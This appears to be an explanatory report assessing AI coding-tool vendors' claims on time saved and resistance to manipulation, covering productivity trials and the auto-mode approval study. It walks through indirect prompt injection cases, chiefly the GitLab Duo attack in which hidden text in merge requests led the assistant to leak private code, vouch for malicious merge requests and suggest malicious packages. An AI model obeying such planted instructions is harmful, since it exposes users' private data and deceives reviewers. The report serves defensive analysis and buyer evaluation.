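# Vendor claims for AI developer tools: time savings, resistance to manipulation, and how to test both independently

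## What are AI developer tools, and why can outsiders manipulate them?

AI developer tools help people write, check and maintain software. Well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, GitLab Duo, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each is built on a large language model, a program that learned from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Vendors sell these tools mainly on the time developers save by typing less and reading less of other people's code. To get those savings, a company usually has to give the tool access to confidential material, such as unreleased source code, internal notes on security flaws, and sometimes the keys that let the company's programs log in to other systems.

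That access matters because outsiders can influence these tools. Someone with no connection to the company can write text where the tool will later read it, such as in a public bug report, and that text can change what the tool does. A buyer therefore has to weigh claims about how well a tool resists manipulation as well as claims about how much time it saves.

### From code completion to agents

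The first widely used products suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed, and the developer accepted them or kept typing. Chat tools then let developers ask in ordinary language for things such as an explanation of an unfamiliar function, a test or a summary of a long discussion. Both are coding assistants, meaning AI tools that suggest, explain or review code while a developer decides what to do with the result. A coding agent goes further by reading files, running commands and changing code by itself over many steps.

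GitLab, whose platform stores companies' code and hosts the discussions around it, went through the whole sequence in a little over two years. It launched its AI product, Duo, in June 2023, according to The Hacker News' *GitLab Duo Vulnerability* (2025). GitLab announced a beta of Duo Chat that November. When chat became generally available in April 2024, GitLab demonstrated it alongside code completion. Chat explained the existing application and simplified some lines, while completion helped write the new feature. By October 2025 GitLab was advertising a public beta in which several agents work in parallel with a developer. The trade publication Techzine describes the resulting Agentic Chat as a tool that can act for developers as well as advise them, within the rights and approvals the customer has set. One product can therefore include both an assistant and an agent, and a customer may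 move from one to the other by switching on a feature.

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a developer asks one to repair a failing test. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, which may be a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a particular file. The model cannot open the file itself. The harness opens it, perhaps after the developer approves the action in a permission prompt, and perhaps inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the tool can reach. The harness then adds the file's contents to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next step. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

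GitLab Duo, for example, has a feature for settling code reviews. It reads a reviewer's comment and the surrounding code, makes the requested change, saves it to the project, posts a summary and closes the discussion.

Each round adds text that can affect every later step. The developer wrote the original request but will not have read most of the text added after it, such as old comments, error messages, documentation from the web, and code by people outside the company.

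### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and other text

A conventional program can keep commands separate from data. For example, when a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, careful programmers send the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats the name as data and will not execute it, no matter how it is worded.

A language model has no comparably firm separation. The vendor's standing instructions, the developer's request and the contents of every file and web page reach it as one sequence of text, and it computes what comes next from all of it. Companies that build models mark the different parts and train the models to give the user's words more weight than words in a document. The training helps, but the models learn this priority from examples, and it can fail on wording that the examples did not cover. GitLab acknowledges in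 its documentation that its guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

Manipulation is also hard to prevent in principle, because developers often want the tool to follow instructions that other people wrote. GitLab's review feature, for example, is meant to do what a reviewer's comment asks, and the reviewer is someone other than the user. A tool that ignored every instruction in the material it read could not fix a bug from a bug report. A useful tool has to act on a comment that asks for a clearer error message and disregard one that asks for a copy of the company's passwords, though both arrive by the same route and in the same kind of English. Telling them apart requires judging what the user would want. Models often get that right, but this is weak protection against someone who can keep rewording the request.

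An attack called indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the tool reads, such as a bug report or web page, to change what the tool does. (A "prompt" is the text that a model receives.) The user types the manipulative text in a direct attack but is the victim of an indirect one, where, as The Hacker News explains, the text sits inside a document or page that the model is designed to process. The attacker needs only permission to write where the tool reads, which public software projects commonly give to anyone with an account.

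### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An injected instruction may merely spoil an answer. It can steal data only if the tool can reach private data, reads content that an untrusted person could have written, and has some way to send data out. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for attacks that depend on this combination.

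Willison's example comes from Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat, which isn't specifically a programming tool. Claude can draw on memories of a user's past conversations, which are the private data. It also has a tool that opens web pages, which meets both of the other conditions because a page may contain hostile instructions and the address Claude requests can carry information to whoever runs the site. To stop a hostile page from getting Claude to put the user's secrets into a new address, Anthropic let the tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. Willison had admired this design, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

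A defender who reliably removes any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the injected text. A tool with no private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only what trusted colleagues have written gives outsiders no way to inject text, and one with no outward connection can't send data out. But customers pay for developer tools that combine all three. For example, a tool that reviews an outsider's contribution against the company's private code and posts its comments online meets all three conditions in normal use.

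The conditions also don't cover every harm. An injected instruction can lead a tool to recommend malicious code even if the tool has no private data and no way to send anything out, and the harm follows if a developer accepts the recommendation. For this sort of reason, GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* defines the third condition more broadly, as action without human approval, which covers damage as well as leaks.

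### GitLab Duo, 2025

In GitLab, an issue is an entry that describes a bug or a task, with a thread of comments below it. A merge request is a proposed change to a project's code. It also has a description and a discussion, and colleagues review it before the change is added.

In November 2024 GitLab announced that customers of its Duo Enterprise package could ask Duo Chat about a merge request. It said reviewers could get answers at once, "saving valuable time", instead of tracing the code by hand or waiting for its author to reply. GitLab suggested asking, for example, whether the change raised any privacy concerns. In May it had made a similar offer for issues, demonstrating a summary of an issue with more than 90 comments that it said let a reader get the gist "without spending hours reading through the comments".

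Duo could save a reviewer time because it read the description, the discussion and the code so that the reviewer did not have to. This also exposed it to manipulation, because any of that material might come from a stranger on a public project, and Duo read even the comments that the reviewer skipped.

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the Israeli firm Legit Security, tested how a stranger could manipulate GitLab Duo. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that his team placed hidden instructions in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in the messages that accompany saved changes, and in source code. Duo followed the instructions in all of these places. The team also found several ways to make the text invisible or unreadable to people while Duo could still read it.

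Hidden text could make Duo suggest code that included a malicious software package. It could also make Duo describe a dangerous link as safe, so that a user who trusted the answer would land on a fake login page. Finally, it could make Duo assure a reviewer that a malicious merge request was harmless. This last result directly undercuts GitLab's sales pitch, which offered Duo as a quick way to find the risks in a merge request.

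The theft of code was more serious. Duo works with the permissions of whoever is using it, so it can open any private project that the user can open. In Legit's demonstration, the attacker hid instructions in a public project, and the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about a file there. Duo followed the hidden instructions, fetched code changes from one of the victim's private projects and embedded them in its answer. When the victim's browser displayed the answer, it sent the code changes to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker did this without having access to the private project. Legit added that the same method would also expose confidential issues, including reports of unfixed security flaws.

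Duo Chat was acting as an assistant here, as defined above, because it answered questions and the developer decided what to do with the answers. Human review comes too late to prevent this kind of leak, because the data has left before the developer can decide anything. Review can help against a bad suggestion, but only if the reviewer notices it.

Legit sells security products and had an interest in a striking result, but GitLab confirmed the central flaw. Legit proved that the attack could work. It did not report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so readers can't work out how often the attack would succeed. It also reported no theft from a real customer.

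### What GitLab accepted, closed and left open

Legit told GitLab about the problem on February 12, 2025 and published its account on May 22. Duo's chat window had been converting each answer into web-page elements line by line as the text arrived, and some elements took effect before the whole answer could be checked. On April 7, GitLab released a fix in version 8.12.0 of the software that displays Duo's answers. The fix cleans up links before the window shows them, exempting only GitLab's documentation site, the customer's own GitLab address and, for the time being, gitlab.com. According to Legit, Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to other outside domains, and the theft it had demonstrated no longer works.

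GitLab's patch removed one of the three conditions, the way to send data out. Simon Willison classed the attack as a familiar one in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, a commentary that reuses the title of Legit's report. He likewise described the patch as a check that links and images refer only to trusted domains. Duo could still reach private projects and read text written by strangers.

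Accounts differ on whether GitLab accepted anything beyond the display flaw as a security issue. Legit Security writes that GitLab acknowledged both the display flaw and the prompt injection as security issues and confirmed that it had fixed them. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab fixed the display flaw but told Legit that it did not regard the other injection risks as a security issue, because they do not directly result in unauthorised access or code execution. GitLab may have changed its position between the two accounts. The patch fits Techzine's version better, since it deals with links and contains nothing about how the model handles hidden instructions. However, the patch would not show changes on GitLab's own servers, so GitLab may have made a further fix there.

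A filter on links does not stop Duo from recommending a malicious package or describing a bad merge request as safe, because neither requires a link.

Techzine also argues that the flaw has little to do with AI, because Duo did not check its input carefully enough. That is fair for the display flaw, a type of error web developers have known about for decades. It is less convincing for the injection, because checking input works well when dangerous input has a recognisable form, and a hostile instruction in plain English can look much like a legitimate one.

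An outside researcher had drawn this distinction for GitLab almost a year before Legit did. On March 15, 2024, while Duo Chat was still in beta, joaxcar (2024), in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, reported a similar leak through HackerOne, a service that passes outsiders' reports of security flaws to companies. A comment on a public issue could make Duo show the victim a harmless-looking link, and clicking it sent the contents of a private issue to the attacker. This version was weaker than Legit's because it needed the click and worked about one time in three. joaxcar separated the injection, which was "probably hard to remediate" because "this is how LLMs work", from Duo's ability to produce links to any site, which GitLab could easily restrict. The report's three remedies included showing links only to approved domains.

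GitLab did essentially that in April 2025, nearly thirteen months later. One of the test cases listed with the patch repeats joaxcar's wording almost exactly, which suggests that the fix was based at least partly on the earlier report. In the meantime, GitLab had made Duo Chat generally available and extended it to merge requests. Its April 2024 announcement promised that Duo Chat would help teams "boost efficiency without sacrificing security".

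In November 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed another flaw that GitLab had already fixed. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025), a logged-in attacker could have used hidden prompts in merge request comments to leak information from confidential issues. The entry rates the severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10, but as in March 2024, the flaw involved a comment, a hidden instruction and a confidential issue.

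The April 2025 release that included the link filter also included a new interface for an agentic version of Duo Chat, which can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent that follows a hidden instruction can give a misleading answer or leak data, and if its permissions allow, it can also change files and run commands.

For a company considering Duo in late 2024, the case raises the questions of whether the benefit was real and how the company could have known about the risk before signing. GitLab said Duo would save customers hours of reading, but its announcements included no measurement of the time saved, and a reviewer who has to double-check Duo's summary loses some of that time. GitLab already had a report of a working attack, but such reports normally stay confidential until the vendor has dealt with them, and in public GitLab described efficiency without any loss of security.

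## What do vendors promise, and which promises can be tested?

In its 2024 announcements, GitLab promised to save time without reducing security, and vendors still sell coding assistants and agents this way. They claim that a tool saves time, that a company needs it, or that it is better than a rival or a human reviewer. On security, they may claim that a tool has a particular feature, such as a sandbox, or that using it leads to a secure result. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A buyer can check for a feature by trying it out, but checking whether a tool is better than a rival requires testing the rival too.

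### Time, necessity and superiority

Claims about time are often too vague to test. GitHub tells readers of its documentation that "Research shows that Copilot increases developer productivity", with a link to the research but no mention of which version, which developers or what period. GitLab (2025) wrote that "every interaction" with its planning agent, Duo Planner, saves time, which a single wasted interaction would refute. The slogan "Move from issue to PR faster", in OpenAI's *AI for your engineering team's most ambitious work*, leaves open how much faster, and faster than what. (A PR, or pull request, is GitHub's name for what GitLab calls a merge request.)

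A large claimed speedup can also overstate how much time a developer saves. When GitLab (2026) launched its Duo Agent Platform in January, it wrote that some developers report "10x productivity gains" from AI tools, but that developers spend only about 20% of their time writing code. If writing code takes 20 of every 100 hours and becomes ten times as fast, it takes 2 hours and the total falls to 82, a saving of 18%. Even instant coding would save only 20%. GitLab calls the overall gain "incremental" and adds that faster coding has left many teams with a longer queue of code to review. It was arguing for a product that also covers the rest of the work, but the arithmetic applies to any tool that speeds up only the writing of code.

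Claims that developers need a tool tend to rest on enthusiasm for it. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, calls Copilot "the competitive advantage developers ask for by name", which is a claim about popularity. Anthropic's customers go further in praising auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code works without asking for approval of each action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, who says the company's standard process for developing software is "really only possible because of auto mode". An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, says the same of agents that work overnight. But Vorwerck also reports that this engineer had started building a substitute before auto mode came out. It used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro may therefore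 have needed some kind of automatic approval, but not necessarily Anthropic's.

A vendor can easily claim superiority if it names neither the rival nor the measure. GitHub's *Copilot* (2025) claims that other tools "might help you write code faster", whereas Copilot helps developers ship better software. GitHub does not name those tools or say how it judges software to be better. Microsoft cites the research firm Gartner, whose 2025 report on AI code assistants ranked GitHub highest for "ability to execute". The same web page carries Gartner's disclaimer that its publications are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

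### Three meanings of "secure"

"Secure" can mean that the vendor protects customers' data, that the tool writes code without security flaws, or that the tool resists manipulation. A product can do well on one and badly on another. In Legit Security's demonstration, GitLab Duo leaked private code even though nobody had broken into GitLab's servers and Duo had not written any faulty code.

GitHub keeps the meanings fairly distinct in its documentation for Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent that works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as pull requests. GitHub scans the agent's code for common flaws, exposed passwords and outside components with known vulnerabilities to make the code safer. It restricts the agent's internet access to prevent leaks. To hinder prompt injection, it removes hidden text and never shows the agent comments by people who lack permission to change the project.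 A buyer can test each of these measures. Removing hidden text would have stopped some of the tricks that worked on Duo, but it does nothing about hostile instructions in visible text. GitHub's *Application card* adds that the agent cannot open any project other than the one it is working on, a restriction that would have prevented the theft in Legit's demonstration.

Sales pages are less carefully worded. Microsoft advertises Copilot's "Embedded security and compliance" with three figures: 34,000 engineers working on security, 15,000 partners with security expertise and more than 100 compliance certifications. These figures describe Microsoft as a whole and mostly concern how well it protects its systems and its customers' data. They are not evidence that outsiders will find the agent hard to manipulate, though a reader who has just learned that Copilot can take on complex tasks by itself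 could easily read them that way.

In *Duo Agent Platform in Action* (2026), GitLab invited customers to a demonstration in June 2026 and promised faster delivery while "strengthening security". The phrase probably refers to safer code, since GitLab's agents help developers find and fix vulnerabilities, but a customer worried about hidden instructions could read it as reassurance that the agents resist them. The name of OpenAI's Codex Security is similarly ambiguous. The product scans customers' code for flaws, so *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's guide to running Codex itself safely, begins by redirecting readers who want the scanner.

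A list of completed safety tests can mislead buyers. GitHub evaluates its Copilot agents for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and vulnerable code. A jailbreak is usually a user's attempt to get a model to break its rules. The list doesn't mention indirect prompt injection by name, though GitHub may count it as a kind of jailbreak. It also gives no failure rates, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about how an agent will respond to a hostile bug report.

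Vendors also use security features as evidence of secure outcomes. When GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, it wrote that adding Copilot to a team "doesn't mean weakening your security posture". It cited three restrictions: the agent could save changes only to its own branches, which are separate lines of work within a project; whoever requested a change could not approve it; and the agent could connect only to a list of trusted internet addresses. These restrictions are useful, but they would leave a company as secure as before only if they covered every risk the agent adds, and a reviewer can still approve a change with a subtle flaw. To support the broader claim, GitHub would have to compare how often security problems occur with and without the agent.

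### How to make a claim testable

A testable claim names the product version, the settings, the users, what the product is compared with, the outcome and the period. For example, GitLab's statement about Duo Planner could become a falsifiable prediction about one company: over the next eight weeks, project managers who use the current release with its default settings will take less time to produce an approved plan than colleagues randomly assigned to work without it.

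Settings matter particularly for security. OpenAI turns off network access for Codex by default, which removes an important way to send data out, but a developer can turn it on. A good test result with the default settings is therefore weak evidence of security for a team that has changed them. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has three modes, according to Cursor's *LLM safety and controls*. The default uses a model to review some actions, another runs commands on an approved list without asking, and the third runs everything. Whether Cursor is secure may therefore depend on the mode.

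Versions matter because vendors change these products often. Anthropic compared Claude Code with Codex in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic named the versions it had tested and acknowledged that the new release could change the results. When a comparison names its versions, a buyer can repeat it or at least see that it is out of date.

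### Automatic approval in Claude Code

In auto mode, a classifier checks each action that Claude Code proposes and either allows or blocks it. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several months of testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", and concludes that it was.

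Anthropic published two comparisons with human approval, and a figure for how much work auto mode users complete. All three leave out part of what a testable claim should include:

| | Paid testers | Flagged sessions | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Settings | Auto mode or permission prompts | Auto mode or permission prompts | Auto mode; the alternative is not given |
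| Users | 1,053 paid testers | Accounts that let Anthropic use their data | Team and Enterprise customers |
| Comparator | A tester answering a permission prompt | Sessions with manual approval | Not given |
| Outcome | Stopping a clearly dangerous command | A severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested | Pull requests shipped |
| Period | Not given | May to June 2026 | Not given |
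| Result | People 13.6%, auto mode 89% | Manual 6.3%, auto mode 2.4% | About 25% more with auto mode |

For the first comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

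The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, which leaves 137 that both stopped and 110 that neither did. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Restoring the permission prompts would hardly have helped, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

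This is good evidence that people who approve one prompt after another are bad at noticing a dangerous one. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It's less clear how closely the testers resembled developers at work. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Vorwerck and the caption of Anthropic's chart both describe a comparison with "developers", while the announcement calls them "paid professional testers". Developers protecting their own projects might do better, but they would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

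Auto mode also lets an agent do more without supervision, which gives it more opportunities to cause harm. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But the testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while the classifier let through only 116. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got past the classifier than past the testers. This is a strong argument for auto mode, at least for commands like those in the study.

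The study included only commands that were "clearly dangerous", whereas a competent attacker would choose one that looked routine. Willison gives the example of an agent installing a malicious software package during an apparently normal set-up, and doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The study also didn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode works "without slowing legitimate tasks", but nobody can judge that claim without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

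The second comparison used sessions from real work that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Anthropic had a model grade the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database, and also grade how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

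These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall. As an invented example, suppose developers ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Applying Anthropic's percentages gives 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. The true numbers may well favour auto mode, but Anthropic has not said how many sessions there were in each mode or how many it flagged.

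Users also chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. If many developers do this, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents simply because they include more of the risky work. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, but riskier work could produce that too. It also didn't say whether the grading model knew which mode each session had used, or how often the model agreed with human experts. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but to show that it does, Anthropic would need to assign the modes at random and count harmful actions in all sessions.

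The claim about output is the weakest of the three. Anthropic writes that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs", but doesn't say whether this means more than other users or more than the same people before they switched. If the comparison is with other users, the most productive developers may have been the first to try auto mode. If it is with the same people before they switched, they may have produced more for another reason, such as a better model. Pull requests also vary greatly in size, and a colleague has to spend time reviewing each one. The figure therefore doesn't show that auto mode saves time. Independent productivity studies measure time savings more directly.

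Anthropic also writes that auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure we tested". Its announcement includes outside red-teaming and an independent injection test in which no attack succeeded against auto mode, but gives no human results for either. Neither of the comparisons with people tested prompt injection separately. The evidence that auto mode beats human approval therefore covers dangerous actions in general and is much weaker for attacks by outsiders.

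The "average user" is also an easy baseline to beat. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it accepts that most of those are probably for safe commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Auto mode adds a check to those sessions. But a team that reviews carefully, or keeps its agent in a sandbox without network access, can't tell from these results whether auto mode would make it safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and careful review of a few important actions may well work better than clicking through hundreds of prompts. In October it announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, but noted that the published data came only from Claude Code.

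### Do vendors hide the risk?

Vendors are often surprisingly frank in their technical documentation. GitLab publishes a table of where its agents can run and which defences apply in each place. It warns that for chat agents on its website and agents in a developer's code editor, "the full trifecta is present" unless the customer strictly limits their tools, and that security "relies primarily on human approval". Agents in the editor have no sandbox by default and no limits on their network connections. GitLab scans for prompt injection, but by default, GitLab.com records suspected attacks without blocking them. GitLab also describes how hidden instructions in a merge request could lead an agent to publish a developer's private login key.

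The warning is very clear, and Anthropic's study makes it more worrying. GitLab relies mainly on human approval where its other defences are weakest, and the study's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The 13.6% figure may not apply to GitLab, where the prompts and users are different, but there is no obvious reason why GitLab's customers wouldn't experience the same fatigue.

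Other vendors give similar warnings about their automatic checks. Cursor describes its modes for running commands as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automatic reviewer in Codex is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

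OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the settings screen for giving Codex network access. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that such features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". OpenAI excludes the labelled features from its standard warranties. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that the company itself does not run Codex with "open-ended outbound access", and that the agent needs approval to connect to unfamiliar sites.

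These vendors do disclose the general risk, mostly in the instructions for people who set up and use the product, but their sales material often leaves it out. GitLab's launch announcement of January 2026 covers access controls, usage reports and the choice of models at length without mentioning prompt injection. OpenAI assures engineering teams that they "stay in control of what ships", but that control doesn't help if an agent leaks data before it ships anything. A manager who chooses a product from pages like these may never see the warnings. Anthropic did better with auto mode, because the announcement that made the safety claim also stated that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

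Warnings without numbers are also of limited use. The warning that no system is immune to attack is true of every product, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. GitLab's table is more useful because it shows which defences are missing and where, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

Vendors' employees can make stronger claims than the sales pages or documentation do. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling an audience, a month before the announcement, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the announcement, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested on Twitter that a better title would have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic's written claim was only that auto mode does at least as well as an average user clicking through prompts, and its evidence does not support Wu's and Shihipar's stronger claims.

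## Do the tools save time, and are they essential?

Studies of developer productivity measure at least four outcomes. Task time is how long a developer takes to finish a piece of work. Code volume is the number of lines, commits (saved changes) or pull requests a developer produces. Delivered software is what users receive, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Perceived benefit is how much time developers believe they save and how much they want to keep the tool. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, a tool can double the volume of code without increasing the amount of delivered software if the extra code waits weeks for review.

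### GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023

The claim that GitHub Copilot makes developers 55% faster comes from an early experiment by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. They measured how long each programmer took to write a simple JavaScript web server that passed twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The Copilot group therefore took 55.8% less time, which means they worked more than twice as fast.

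Only 35 people in each group finished, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 21% to 89%. Copilot very probably helped with this task, but the task was unlike most professional work. The server didn't have to handle real network traffic, and participants didn't have to understand a large existing program or satisfy a reviewer. They also earned $160 if they finished within half an hour but only $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single standardised task and did not examine the quality of the code. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. They chose the task, though automatic timing gave them little room to favour Copilot in the measurement.

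In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed later experiments covering ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, the researchers estimated that those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the academics analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked for Microsoft, and an MIT initiative on generative AI funded two others.

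A "completed task" in these trials was a pull request, so the 26% measures code volume and does not directly measure hours saved. The researchers also had to allow for the many developers who received access and ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks. If half of an invited group uses the tool and the whole group completes 13% more tasks than the group without access, the users must have completed 26% more, assuming the invitation made no difference to the non-users. This correction is standard, but it also magnifies random variation, and the 95% interval here runs from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too, only weeks after reminder emails had raised the sign-up rate above 40%.

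These experiments are good evidence that Copilot helped some developers write more code in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly completed code as they typed. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, so it was still unclear how much AI would help people who already knew their work well.

### METR's trial in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks in total and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude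 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Timing tasks that developers had defined before the coin flip largely avoided a weakness of counting pull requests. A developer with an AI tool may write longer code, or split one change into several pull requests, without getting more done. The researchers also wanted real work because they thought a basic web server, like the one in the Copilot experiment, was unrepresentative and probably resembled code in the models' training data.

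Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Economics experts who had read a detailed description of the trial predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts who had read it predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to help in this one. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers had little need for explanations of their own code, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The tools have changed a great deal since. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much time a coding agent saves in late 2026. It also found that experienced professionals can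 use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it speeds them up, and that finding is likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the results were unreliable. For the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

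Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes whether AI saved time or made no difference. The data for the returning developers are compatible with a saving of more than a third.

METR's main concern was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Each task they submitted had a 50% chance of being assigned to the group without AI, so they had the most reason to hold back the tasks where AI would help most, which distorts the result. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

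Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts each of the other four to one hour. Doing all ten with AI takes 28 hours instead of 40, a saving of 30%. But if the developer leaves the four tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving. Random assignment can't fix this, because it happens after the developer has decided which tasks to submit and makes the comparison fair only for those tasks.

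The same thing can happen with people, since developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to join the study. It can also happen after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, working without AI looks faster than it is.

METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Growing enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise in refusals, though METR thinks it was the main cause. Agents also made it hard to measure how many hours a task took, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs, and some run several agents at once.

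METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the true saving. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, but people can be wrong about the average effect and still be right about which tasks benefit more. An outside analyst writing as TFD checked this with the trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the bias lowers its estimates. It also suggests that the developers' expectations were too high, although the tasks they held back may have been more extreme than any they submitted.

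METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Trials that compare one model with another

Giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

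The 1.8 figure compares two models, and nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it isn't comparable to the 19% slowdown of 2025. It also comes from a single task that suits AI tools unusually well, because anyone can check progress by timing the script.

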